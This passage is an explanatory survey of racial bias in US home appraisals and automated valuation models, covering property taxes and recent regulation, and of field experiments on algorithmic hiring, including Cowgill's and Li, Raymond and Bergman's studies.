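They found no such pattern in home purchases, where appraisers had a contract price to aim at. In New Century's purchase applications, only 2% to 3% of appraisals were low, whatever the buyer's race.

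### The appraiser's own race and sex

About 90% of US appraisers are white, but Ambrose and colleagues, who inferred each appraiser's race from their name, found a gap with both white and Black appraisers. Black owners' appraisals were 0.8 points lower than white owners' when the appraiser was white, and 0.6 points lower when the appraiser was Black. Jackson found that, on purchases, minority appraisers gave low appraisals more often than white appraisers did, even when the buyer was white.

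The appraiser's race makes little difference to the gap. Ambrose and colleagues suggest that appraisers of every race may share an implicit bias, but unrecorded differences between the homes would also explain the finding. In either case, hiring more minority appraisers would not remove the gap from the labels.

They also looked for individual appraisers who treated owners differently, among 7,922 who had valued at least two homes for white owners and two for minority owners. Of these, 1.8% gave minority owners significantly lower values and 2.4% gave them significantly higher ones. Chance alone would produce about 2.5% of each. But with so few appraisals per person, the test could detect only very large differences, and would miss an appraiser who regularly valued minority owners' homes 1% lower.

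The appraiser's sex seems to matter little as well. *Appraisal and Gender* (Conklin, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) used mortgages from 2000 to 2007 to test whether male and female appraisers value homes differently, including homes of different racial groups. With some exceptions, it found no meaningful differences.

### Two appraisers, one house

Press reports describe much larger gaps. Lilien recounts the case of Paul and Tanesha Austin, a Black couple in California whose home was appraised at $995,000. A second appraisal, for which a white friend took their place, valued it at $1.48 million.

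Lilien's organisation, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, tried to repeat this kind of comparison systematically. It recruited four couples in the Baltimore area, each with one Black and one white partner, and ran seven tests. In each test, two randomly chosen appraisers valued the same home on different days. One appraiser met only the Black partner and the other met only the white partner, and the couple removed photographs and other objects that suggested the absent partner's race.

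In this design, both appraisers see the same house, so differences in location, condition and neighbourhood income can't explain a gap between their values. Ordinary disagreement between appraisers still could. In the six tests that produced two values, the white partners' values were $6,833 higher on average. Two of those tests had gaps of $40,000 and $46,000 in the white partner's favour, so across the other four, the Black partners' values were higher by a net $45,000.

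Six tests with such varied results can't establish an average gap. Even if those four tests had all come out the same, the standard error of the average would be about $11,500, which is larger than the average.

The behavior of three appraisers is more suggestive. One took part in both tests with large gaps. He gave the lower value when he met a Black owner and the higher value when he met a white one, so he wasn't simply strict. Another took nearly 11 weeks to send a report to a Black owner but 17 days to send one to a white owner of a different home. A third inspected a Black owner's home and never sent a report. But these are only three people, and a larger study with the same design could show whether they are typical.

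### Similar homes in different neighbourhoods

The largest gaps come from comparing homes in white neighbourhoods with similar homes elsewhere. *Those claims of appraisal bias another study backs them up* (2022), an article in the property news outlet Inman, describes a study by the nonprofit Eruka and Washington University in St. Louis. The study found that appraisers valued homes in mostly white neighbourhoods at twice as much as homes in communities of colour with similar housing, socioeconomic status and access to amenities.

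A 2018 Brookings Institution report, often cited alongside such studies, found that homes in Black neighbourhoods were worth about 23% less than similar homes elsewhere. Lilien describes these values as appraisals, but according to Jackson they were owners' estimates and list prices. The result is therefore evidence about the housing market and not directly about appraisers.

Appraisers could produce such a gap without adding any bias. If buyers pay less for the same house in a Black neighbourhood, comparable homes there will have sold for less, and an appraiser who follows the rules will report a lower value. Lilien accepts that homes in communities of colour would be valued less even if every appraiser were unbiased. Pinto and Peter argue that differences in income, creditworthiness and similar factors, rather than race, explain the gap.

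Part of this dispute is about which differences researchers should control for. If lower incomes reduce what buyers can pay, ignoring income will exaggerate the effect of race. But if discrimination helped to lower those incomes, controlling for income removes some of the effect of discrimination. Similarly, Freddie Mac's researchers left out borrowers' credit scores because appraisers aren't supposed to consider them and because they can act as proxies for race.

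The sociologists Junia Howell and Elizabeth Korver-Glenn interviewed appraisers in Harris County, Texas, to learn how they think about neighbourhoods. According to Lilien's summary, one appraiser said that a neighbourhood's socioeconomic status falls when ethnic minorities move in, and another regarded all communities of colour as comparable, whatever their residents' incomes. An appraiser with the second view might value a house in a prosperous Black neighbourhood using sales from a poor one. The interviews show how bias could affect the choice of comparables, but not how often it does.

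### What a model would receive as its labels

The studies report their results in different units. The table converts them to a share of the home's value.

| Benchmark | Comparison | Gap | On a $300,000 home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | Majority-minority and majority-white tracts, no controls (Jackson) | 0.3% | $800 |
| Automated estimate | Black and white owners in the same type of neighbourhood (Williamson and Palim) | 1.0–2.1% | $3,000–$6,300 |
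| Automated estimate | Black and white owners, with controls (Ambrose and colleagues) | 0.9%, or 3.6% after correcting the AVM | $2,700 or $10,800 |
| Second appraiser | Black and white partners in the same home (Lilien) | 1.7%, could be chance | $5,100 |
| Similar homes elsewhere | White neighbourhoods and communities of colour (Inman) | 50% | $150,000 |

The figure in the first row is the share of low appraisals multiplied by their average shortfall. It ignores appraisals above the contract price, as lenders do. The figure is small because the contract price already reflects any discount that buyers apply to a neighbourhood. The figure in the last row includes that discount.

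A model trained on purchase appraisals would therefore learn mostly what buyers pay, including the discount. Training on final sale prices instead would not fully remove appraisers' influence. Williamson and Palim cite research showing that more than half of buyers renegotiate after a low appraisal. Freddie Mac's researchers point out that the reduced price can then be used as a comparable sale in the next appraisal.

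Results also depend on which appraisals a study includes. Jackson found that a low appraisal raised the chance of a lender refusing the loan by 4.2 percentage points, when lenders refused only about 4% of all applications. A dataset of completed loans would therefore leave out many of the lowest appraisals and understate how often appraisers disagree with the price. Grodzicki and colleagues avoided this by including appraisals for loans that never went ahead.

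Refinance appraisals have no contract price as a reference, so they leave more room for bias against individual owners than purchase appraisals do. A model trained on them would spread this bias differently, because property records usually give a home's location but not its owner's race. Suppose appraisers take 1% off every Black-owned home. Appraisals will average 0.8% too low in a tract where 80% of owners are Black, and 0.1% too low in a tract where 10% are. A model that knows only the location will undervalue every home in a tract by that tract's average. White-owned homes in the first tract will be undervalued by 0.8%, although appraisers never marked them down, while Black-owned homes in the second will be undervalued by 0.1% instead of 1%.

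## Automated home valuations compared with sale prices and appraisals

Most automated valuation models (AVMs) learn from sale prices, so any bias they inherit is more likely to come from buyers and sellers than from appraisers. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, compared one commercial AVM with sale prices in two American metropolitan areas. The model did not consistently undervalue homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but its errors, as a percentage of the sale price, were about twice as large there. Two companies that sell AVMs report no racial bias in theirs. These tests cannot show whether the sale prices themselves are fair.

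### How an AVM learns a price

To build a simple AVM, a company collects records of past sales. Each sale is a training example, with the price as the label and facts such as the home's floor area, age and location as the inputs. A regression then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the price. Suppose the estimate for one town is $60,000 plus $120 per square foot, with $15,000 more for a second bathroom and $30,000 less if the home is east of the railway. A 1,500-square-foot home with two bathrooms east of the railway would be valued at $225,000.

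The regression doesn't show why homes east of the railway sell for less. Buyers may dislike the noise, the schools may be worse, or buyers may be avoiding the people who live there. The estimate falls by $30,000 whatever the reason.

Commercial automated valuation models (AVMs) use more data and often more flexible methods. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, Zhu, Neal and Young (2024) describe AVMs as formulas that combine a property's characteristics with local market information and price trends, and note that the algorithms rely on comparable sales. They write that an AVM and an appraiser both estimate what a home would sell for under current market conditions.

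A home's sale price is a correct outcome label for a model that predicts what the home will sell for. If the model is meant to estimate what the home would be worth in a market without discrimination, the price is closer to a decision label, because it records what one buyer and one seller agreed to.

Some AVMs learn from appraisals instead of sale prices, including the two Fannie Mae models that Williamson and Palim used. Appraisers also influence the sale prices that other AVMs learn from, because many buyers renegotiate after a low appraisal.

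Relying on sale prices also creates a selection problem, because only homes that sold recently have a recent price, while lenders also need values for homes being refinanced. If homes that rarely come up for sale differ from the others in ways that aren't recorded, an AVM will be less accurate for them, and a test on sale prices won't reveal it.

### Direction and size of errors

An AVM's error on a home is its estimate minus the sale price. Researchers summarise these errors in at least three ways, and a model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. In the table, an AVM values two homes in each of three imaginary neighbourhoods.

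| Neighbourhood | Price of each home | AVM's estimates | Average error | Average size of error | Size as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $330,000 | $310,000 and $350,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 6.1% |
| South | $130,000 | $110,000 and $150,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 15.4% |
| East | $130,000 | $120,000 and $120,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 | 7.7% |

In both North and South, one estimate is $20,000 too low and the other is $20,000 too high, so the errors cancel out. But homes in South cost less, so $20,000 is a much larger share of the price. East is the only neighbourhood that the model systematically undervalues, yet its percentage error is half South's.

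The average error measures bias, while the other two measures also reflect noise. Noise can still harm individual owners. If the owner of the undervalued home in South wants to borrow 80% of its value, the estimate of $110,000 limits the loan to $88,000, instead of the $104,000 that the sale price would have allowed. The owner of the overvalued home could borrow $120,000, which leaves the lender little margin if it has to sell the home for $130,000.

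### The Urban Institute's audits

The Urban Institute's first study of errors in automated valuation models (AVMs), published in December 2020, found larger errors relative to the sale price in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones, according to The MReport, a mortgage trade publication. Neal, Zhu and Young (2021), in *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, attributed the difference to consistently lower sale prices in those neighbourhoods.

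In their more detailed 2024 study, Zhu and colleagues compared home prices in parts of the Atlanta and Memphis areas with estimates from one commercial AVM, whose supplier chose to stay anonymous. They classed a census tract as majority-Black or majority-white if that group made up more than half of its households, and left out all other tracts.

The results differed across the three measures of error. From 2005 to 2018, the average signed error did not differ systematically between majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods, although in Memphis it tended to be slightly below zero in majority-Black ones. Errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods were smaller in dollars in almost every year, but roughly twice as large as a share of the price. In Atlanta in 2009, during the housing slump, percentage errors averaged 64% in majority-Black neighbourhoods and 24% in majority-white ones.

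By 2018 the averages across both areas were 36.3% and 13.8%. The average home was worth about $128,000 in the majority-Black neighbourhoods and $329,000 in the majority-white ones.

Some of the errors behind the 36.3% average must be very large overestimates. The errors had a standard deviation of 58 percentage points, which is possible with that average only if some exceed 100% of the price, and an estimate can't be more than 100% too low without being negative. The largest errors are probably on homes that sold for very little. If a run-down house sells for $30,000 and the AVM estimates $90,000, the error is 200%, and a few such sales can raise the average considerably.

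Zhu and colleagues then tried to explain the gap, using about 62,600 sales from 2018. The table shows how many percentage points larger the error was in majority-Black neighbourhoods as they added controls to a regression.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in percentage error |
|---|---|
| County | 21.0 |
| The same, plus the home's value | 4.8 |
| The same, plus how much local homes vary in age and value | 4.0 |
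| The same, plus gentrification, forced sales, income, number of households and turnover | 3.6 |
| The same, plus the home's exterior condition | 3.5 |

Differences in home value account for more than three-quarters of the gap. This is partly because the researchers divided every error by the price, which makes the same dollar error count for more on a cheaper home. But Zhu and colleagues think that past discrimination helped make homes in these neighbourhoods cheap. If they are right, controlling for value removes some of the effect of discrimination from the comparison.

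Errors were also larger where local homes varied more in value, presumably because nearby sales then predict a home's price less well. Gentrification added about 2 points to the error. Prices in gentrifying areas can rise faster than a model trained on past sales predicts. Forced sales such as foreclosures were three times as common in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but their share had no measurable effect on the error after controlling for the other factors.

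Many automated valuation models (AVMs) have lacked data on a home's condition. The researchers obtained ratings from CAPE Analytics, whose software grades roofs, yards and driveways in aerial photographs. In Atlanta, 46% of homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were in poor condition, compared with 34% in majority-white ones. The AVM's error was 4.4 points larger for homes in poor condition than for similar homes in good condition. Yet allowing for condition barely changed the gap in error between majority-Black and majority-white neighbourhoods. The ratings cover only the outside of homes, so interior condition might explain some of the remaining gap. In a national survey, exterior and interior condition had a correlation of 0.67.

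Zhu and colleagues also replaced the regression with LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the size of the AVM's errors. Its predictions were typically off by 40.4 percentage points, compared with 46.2 for the regression. The researchers then reran the predictions for homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods, changing only the entry for the neighbourhood's majority race. The average predicted error fell from 36.2% to 31.2%. They call this 5-point difference an upper limit on the racial disparity.

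A gap of 3.5 to 5 percentage points is about $4,500 to $6,500 on a $130,000 home. Zhu and colleagues suggest that historical racism could be a key factor, but their analysis can't separate it from other neighbourhood differences missing from the data. The LightGBM figure also depends on predictions for homes that may be rare in practice, such as very cheap ones in majority-white areas.

In *To Err Is Automated*, Neal, Perry and Zhu looked more directly for the influence of history by laying 1930s lending-risk maps over Atlanta home sales from 2018. A federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, had graded neighbourhoods in American cities by how risky it considered lending there and coloured the lowest grade red, hence the word "redlining". AVM errors averaged 43.1% in historically redlined majority-Black neighbourhoods, 31.1% in all majority-Black neighbourhoods and 12.5% in majority-white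 ones. With other factors held constant, errors were 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas, or about $8,450 on a home that sold for $148,296.

### Studies by companies that sell AVMs

Veros Real Estate Solutions tested its own automated valuation model against purchase prices in 50 Chicago ZIP codes. The company found that the size of the errors did not depend on an area's racial makeup, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. The differences for mostly Black, Hispanic and Asian areas were one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) or less, and statistically insignificant. The study accounted for the homes' age and number of rooms and the share of homes sold.

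Reena Agrawal, one of the study's two authors, suggested that the results differed from the Urban Institute's because the models were different. Veros also used the median error, which is unaffected by how large the worst errors are, while Zhu and colleagues used the mean. Suppose an AVM is 10% out on every home in one neighbourhood, while in another it is 10% out on nine homes and 200% out on the tenth. The median error is 10% in both, but the mean is 10% in the first and 29% in the second. An AVM could therefore pass Veros's test and still make large errors much more often in Black neighbourhoods. ZIP codes are also larger than most census tracts, and one ZIP code can contain both Black and white neighbourhoods.

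HouseCanary, a brokerage known for its valuation technology, checked whether its home valuations erred high or low. According to National Mortgage Professional's *HouseCanary* (2021), the company found that its valuations tended to become more favourable to homeowners as a neighbourhood's share of minority residents rose. It contrasted this with Freddie Mac's finding that appraisals come in low more often in such neighbourhoods.

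"More favourable" means higher relative to the sale price, not necessarily more accurate. An AVM with too little information about location would produce the same pattern, because its estimates would be too close to the regional average and it would overvalue homes in cheap neighbourhoods.

The contrast with Freddie Mac's figures is also weak evidence. Appraisers know the contract price and rarely report a value below it, whereas the estimate from an AVM that has to predict the price will fall below it about half the time, even if the AVM has no bias. Both sets of figures can show how each method's results change with the makeup of the neighbourhood, but not which method treats owners better.

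Both companies tested products they sell and had a commercial interest in finding them fair, though they may still be right about those products. The Urban Institute's detailed results come from two metropolitan areas in the South. Veros's AVM might be better than the one tested there, or Chicago's homes might be easier to value. Veros acknowledged that it had studied only one city and said it planned to look at others. An outside researcher could resolve much of the disagreement by running several AVMs on the same sales and reporting the mean, the median and the direction of the errors for each.

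### AVMs as a benchmark for appraisers

Some researchers use AVMs to judge appraisers, reasoning that a program without data on the owner's race cannot treat owners differently. *Automated valuation models may eliminate racial bias in appraisals*, in National Mortgage News, reports one such comparison by AEI, the think tank where Pinto and Peter work. Using automated valuations that left out race and location, AEI found a gap between Black and white owners of 0.7% on refinancings and 0.8% on purchases. With race and location included, the gaps were 2.3% and 2.4%. If the appraisals were the same in both comparisons, the choice of benchmark alone roughly tripled the gap.

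One way an uneven automated valuation model (AVM) can mislead is by sharing the appraisers' bias, a problem that Ambrose and colleagues tried to correct for. If appraisers undervalue minority-owned homes by 3% and the AVM undervalues them by 2%, the comparison will show a gap of only about 1%.

Noise can also make large disagreements more common, even when the AVM is right on average. Suppose the difference between appraisals and AVM estimates has a standard deviation of 8% in one neighbourhood and 12% in another, purely because the AVM is less precise in the second. The share of appraisals at least 10% above the AVM will be about 11% in the first and 20% in the second, and the share at least 10% below will rise just as much. Noise can't fully explain Williamson and Palim's results, however, because white owners in majority-Black neighbourhoods received very high appraisals more often than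 Black owners did, but didn't receive very low ones more often.

Using purchase prices to compare appraisers with AVMs makes the appraisers look far more accurate, because they have seen the contract price and the AVMs have to predict it. A fairer test would use homes that owners refinanced and later sold, since neither the appraiser nor the AVM has a contract price to copy at the time of the refinancing. Researchers could then compare both estimates with the later sale price, adjusted for changes in the market, to see which was closer and for which owners.

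### Prices that already contain a discount

All of these tests treat the sale price as the right answer. Zhu and colleagues also use it as their benchmark, but warn that a home's price may be very different from its true value because of the history of racism in housing. They recommend that future research try to measure true value.

The 2018 Brookings Institution report estimated that homes in Black neighbourhoods are discounted by about 23%. Zhu and colleagues cite its estimates that this costs up to $48,000 per home and $156 billion in total. Suppose two identical houses sell for $300,000 in a white neighbourhood and $231,000 in a Black one, a discount of 23%. An AVM that predicts both prices exactly has no error on any of the three measures, and it inherits the whole discount. An owner allowed to borrow 80% of the estimate could borrow $240,000 against the first house and $184,800 against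 the second.

Suppose an engineer removes the discount, so that the AVM values both houses at $300,000. Its valuation of the second house would then be $69,000, or 30%, above the sale price. The auditors, testing against sale prices, would conclude that the AVM had become much less accurate in Black neighbourhoods.

Whether the corrected estimate is better depends on who is using it. If the owner of the second house borrowed $240,000 and stopped paying, the lender could sell the house for only about $231,000 and would lose money. A lender therefore has good reason to want the price buyers will pay. Someone calculating how much wealth homeowners have lost to discrimination needs the corrected figure, which no sales record contains.

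The size and cause of the discount are in dispute. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* reports that Pinto and Peter reran the analysis on public data and got the same results, but objected to the method. One of their main objections is that it leaves out residents' buying power. An AVM would learn the discount whatever its cause, but the dispute affects how much of the discount should be called bias.

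Controlling for schools, parks and shops raises the same difficulty as controlling for income. Howell (2023), one of the sociologists who interviewed appraisers in Texas, told federal appraisal regulators that most people raised in the United States learn to judge a property's worth by such amenities. Howell argues that these amenities are not randomly distributed, because governments and industry leaders invested heavily in white communities. An AVM that adjusts for amenities would therefore reflect those investments in its estimates, even without using race.

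Neal and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, 2018 prices in Atlanta were 49.3% lower in redlined areas and 64.2% lower in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones. These figures need caution because the raw difference in average home values in Zhu and colleagues' data for Atlanta and Memphis was 61%, which suggests that the controls behind the 64.2% explained very little. The lower prices in redlined areas also don't prove that the redlining map caused them, because the agency that graded the areas may have given poor grades to places that were already cheap.

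### Property taxes

A high estimate helps an owner who wants to borrow, but it raises the owner's tax bill when the government uses it to set a tax. Local governments in the United States tax homes on an assessed value, often set with the help of a computer model. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that Black and Hispanic residents bore a tax burden 10% to 13% higher than white residents in the same tax jurisdiction, relative to the market value of their homes.

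One reason is that assessments reflect differences between neighbourhoods less than prices do. Suppose a county assesses two similar houses at $200,000 each. One would sell for $250,000 and the other, in a Black neighbourhood, for $160,000. At a tax rate of 1%, both owners pay $2,000, which is 0.8% of the first home's price and 1.25% of the second's. Differences in who appeals against an assessment, and who wins, add to the gap. Avenancio-León and Howard calculate that using price indexes for small areas to set assessments would remove more than half of the inequality.

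An owner in a Black neighbourhood sells at a discount but pays property tax as if the discount didn't exist. A model that followed sale prices more closely would make the tax less unfair, but in lending it would pass the discount on. HouseCanary found that its values become more favourable to owners as the minority share rises, which would hurt those owners if a county used the same values for taxation.

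### US rules at the end of 2026

Since October 1, 2025, a federal rule has required mortgage lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, to maintain quality controls for automated valuation models (AVMs). Six agencies issued the rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), to implement part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law. The controls must ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest and include random testing. They must also ensure that AVMs comply with nondiscrimination laws. The rule applies to models used to value a consumer's main home as security for a mortgage, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

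The agencies chose to let lenders design controls that suit their size and risks, and did not prescribe a test for discrimination. Some commenters asked for more guidance on this point. Others wanted the rule to apply to AVM developers, since lenders have no control over how developers build the models. The agencies kept the obligation on lenders and said that developers and outside testers could help them meet it.

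This flexibility lets a lender test an AVM on average error, dollar error or percentage error. In Atlanta, the AVM that Zhu and colleagues examined would do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. The rule also excludes AVMs that lenders use only to monitor loans they have already made.

The federal government has withdrawn several other measures on valuation. In March 2025 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rescinded its guidance on fair housing in appraisals and on reconsiderations of value, which are borrowers' requests for a review of an appraisal. The National Association of Realtors' *HUD and OMB Announce Termination of Policies Introduced Under PAVE Task Force* lists the withdrawn policies, which came from a task force that the Biden administration set up in 2021 to address appraisal bias. HUD disbanded the task force in 2025. In February 2026 the FHFA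 repealed its fair lending regulation, *Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans* (2026). According to Cooley's *FHFA Repeals Fair Housing and Fair Lending Rule*, the regulation had required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to collect borrowers' language preferences and publish annual performance reports, among other things.

Goldstein and Squires (2026), in *Mortgage lending transparency matters more than ever*, write that the FHFA has not released annual appraisal figures for any year after 2023. The newspaper's summary of their column says the administration repealed requirements to collect appraisal data, but the column describes a stop in publication. They argue that federal scrutiny made both low and high appraisals less common in the early 2020s. Newer figures could show whether the improvement lasted after the policies ended, but they would not prove the cause, because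 the rate of low appraisals also changes with the market. For example, it jumped in 2021 while prices were rising quickly.

Congress has since restored one of the withdrawn protections in a different form. The *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) became law on July 11, 2026, without the president's signature, as the law firm Orrick reported. Section 704 directs four federal housing agencies to require that lenders of federally backed mortgages have a procedure for borrowers who request a reconsideration of value or another appraisal. The Act does not set a common standard for these procedures, although the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) describes it as creating consistent standards across the mortgage industry.

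The Act also requires the head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report by March 8, 2027 on whether a public database of individual appraisals is feasible. The report must consider privacy and cost, and whether the database could include AVM estimates and records going back to 2017. It must also consider matching the appraisals with the data that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which record applicants' race and whether the lender approved the loan.

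A database of this kind could provide the test that comparisons of appraisers and AVMs have lacked. For homes that owners refinanced and later sold, researchers could add the sale price from public records and measure the appraiser's error and the AVM's error against it, separately for Black and white owners. If the AVM's errors differed less between the two groups than the appraisers' errors did, the model would be reducing the appraisers' bias, as measured against sale prices. If the database included appraisals from refused applications, researchers could also study the low values that stopped a loan. The database could not show what homes would sell for without discrimination, because all its values would come from the existing market.

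## Field experiments in hiring

An employer can find out how rejected applicants would have done by interviewing some of them anyway. One company did this by training an algorithm on its own judgments and letting it override recruiters in randomly chosen cases. The extra candidates passed their interviews more often than candidates whom the recruiters and the algorithm both approved. However, another company's records show that an ordinary model trained on that company's judgments would have more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants.

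A firm usually judges an applicant several times. A recruiter reads the résumé and decides whether to grant an interview, interviewers decide who passes, and the firm makes an offer, which the applicant may decline. Managers later rate the people who join. A model can learn from labels produced at any of these steps, and every label except the applicant's answer to the offer records someone's opinion of the applicant.

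### How inconsistent recruiters can help

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) studies an algorithm trained to predict whether a candidate both got an interview and passed it. Candidates who never got an interview count as failures, so the label is Y × S from Rambachan and Roth's model.

A recruiter has to choose between two candidates. One belongs to a group the recruiter dislikes but is the better candidate, with a chance p₁ of passing the interview. The other has a smaller chance, p₀. The recruiter earns r if the chosen candidate passes and gets a private satisfaction b from choosing the favoured one. The recruiter is also inconsistent, because of mood, weather or anything else unrelated to the candidates. Cowgill represents this as a random amount η, which may be negative, added to the appeal of the disfavoured candidate. The recruiter chooses that candidate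 when

r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b.

Let q be the share of choices in which this happens, which Cowgill assumes is at most half. The records will show a success for a share q·p₁ of the disfavoured candidates and (1 − q)·p₀ of the favoured ones. The algorithm always chooses the type with the higher figure, so it chooses the disfavoured candidate when

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

The algorithm is less biased than the recruiter above this threshold and codifies the bias below it. If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 40%, the threshold is 40%. The table shows what happens in 100 choices.

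| Times recruiter picks disfavoured candidate | Recorded successes, disfavoured | Recorded successes, favoured | Algorithm always picks | Recruiter's candidates who pass | Algorithm's candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | favoured | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 18 | 28 | favoured | 46 | 40 |
| 45 | 27 | 22 | disfavoured | 49 | 60 |

If a recruiter never makes an exception, the algorithm has nothing to learn from and copies the recruiter exactly. In the second row, the algorithm makes matters worse by removing the inconsistency that had given disfavoured candidates 30 interviews, so they get none. In the third row, the recruiter makes enough exceptions for these candidates' success to show up in the records.

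The better the disfavoured candidates are, the fewer exceptions are needed. If disfavoured candidates passed 90% of the time and the others 10%, the threshold would be only 10%. If both types were equally good, it would be 50%, which a biased recruiter never exceeds. With this label, noise can help disfavoured candidates only if they are better than the other candidates.

The threshold exists because the label counts people without interviews as failures. An engineer who trained only on interviewed candidates would see pass rates of 60% and 40% whether the recruiter made exceptions 5% of the time or 45%. This result depends on Cowgill's assumption that exceptions are random. If recruiters instead based exceptions on informative but unrecorded impressions, bias reversal could occur.

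Cowgill's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's theorem that more prejudice makes this label less favourable to the disliked group. That also happens here, since q falls as b rises. Cowgill compares the algorithm's final choices with the recruiter's, and the algorithm's choices can be less biased even when its predictions for the disliked group are still too low.

The mechanism can fail if interviewers are biased. If they fail a share δ of the disfavoured candidates who deserve to pass, the recorded success rate drops to q·p₁·(1 − δ). When δ is above (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, even a recruiter who chose at random could not compensate. In the example, that limit is one third.

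Engineers who rely on the usual test of a model could also pass over the cases where an algorithm would help most. In the third row of the table, the algorithm agrees with the recruiter in only 45 of 100 choices, compared with 70 in the second row. Cowgill adds that experts may be poor sources of training labels for the same reason. If they are biased but very consistent, they make too few exceptions.

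### Overriding recruiters at random

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company's algorithm learned from four years of applications, several hundred thousand in all, to predict whether an applicant received a job offer. Its designers ignored the fact that human screeners had decided who got an interview. The inputs were education, past jobs, listed skills and counts of the words on each résumé. Such models generally leave out names and demographic data.

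Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 new applications and approved about 800 that had at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. Half of these candidates, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. Human screeners reviewed the other half as usual, along with everyone the algorithm had not approved. Interviewers and applicants didn't know about the experiment.

The screeners interviewed about 50% of the approved candidates who reached them in the usual way. The automatic interviews raised this share by 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20% had withdrawn. Cowgill estimated how often the additional candidates passed by dividing the difference in offers between the two halves by the difference in interviews. The pass rate was 37%, so the 30 additional interviews per 100 approved candidates led to about 11 more offers.

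Cowgill reports that these candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer (about 15% in the paper's results section) and 12% less likely to show signs of having a competing offer. Those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted.

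The candidates who gained generally had unconventional backgrounds. They included women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral, earlier work experience or a job at a competitor. The effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The 2020 draft gives no figures for individual groups.

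Interview results are also human judgments. The interviewers were employees who mostly made up their own questions. They didn't know how a candidate had been selected, but they could see who the candidate was, so any prejudice they had would have affected both the algorithm's training labels and the test of its picks. Code output depends less on anyone's opinion, but it is a crude measure of a programmer and exists only for people who passed the interview.

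The override also never took an interview away from anyone. The results describe people the algorithm added to the list, but a company that replaced its screeners with the algorithm would also lose the candidates that only the screeners would have chosen.

Cowgill warns against judging an algorithm by its weights. An algorithm can subtract points for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters penalise inexperience more. In the experiment, the weight on a trait and the algorithm's effect on people with that trait often had opposite signs.

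### Rewarding exploration

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) trained models to predict whether a firm would hire an applicant, meaning that the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted. Unlike Cowgill's company, they trained only on applicants who had reached an interview. Their data came from 88,666 applications to a large American firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and nine out of ten interviews ended without a hire.

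Their first model used ordinary supervised learning and chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. A second algorithm added an exploration bonus for applicants about whom the training data revealed little. Its score was

predicted chance + 1.96 × B, where B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)].

Here x lists an applicant's recorded features and x̄ lists the average of each feature. V measures how much the features vary, separately and together, in the training data. B is large for applicants whose features are rare in that data, because predictions about them are uncertain. The multiplier 1.96 comes from the usual 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

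Suppose the only recorded feature is whether someone studied theatre, and 50 of the 1,000 people in the training data did. The bonus is then 0.27 for theatre graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. If the predicted chance of being hired is 8% for theatre graduates and 20% for the others, theatre graduates score 0.35 and the others 0.21, so theatre graduates get the interviews. After 150 more of them have been interviewed, their bonus falls to 0.13. If the firm hired 8% of them, as predicted, they score 0.21 against 0.23 for the others, and the algorithm stops choosing them. If the firm hired many more than predicted, the prediction rises and the algorithm keeps choosing them.

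Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from before 2018 and used them to select from 39,947 later ones, with the same number of interviews as the recruiters had.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 33% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired if interviewed | – | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

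The ordinary model widened the gap between Black and Hispanic applicants' share of applications and their share of interviews, but it chose more women than the recruiters did. Training on the same label therefore had opposite effects on two groups that are both under-represented in these jobs.

The study evaluated both algorithms on past data, and neither ever decided who got an interview. The demographic figures are simple counts, because the firm had demographic data for every applicant. The hiring rates are less certain because of selective labels. Li and colleagues estimated them by reweighting the interviewed applicants to resemble the algorithm's choices, which assumes that recruiters did not select people for reasons missing from the data.

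The researchers tested that assumption by comparing screeners, since the firm assigned applicants to them at random. If screeners were good at spotting unrecorded talent, applicants who passed a strict screener should have done better in interviews than those who passed a lenient one, but they did not. The researchers also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient screener. Within this group, the firm more often hired applicants with high scores from either model. High scorers on the ordinary model were less likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the exploring algorithm were more likely to be.

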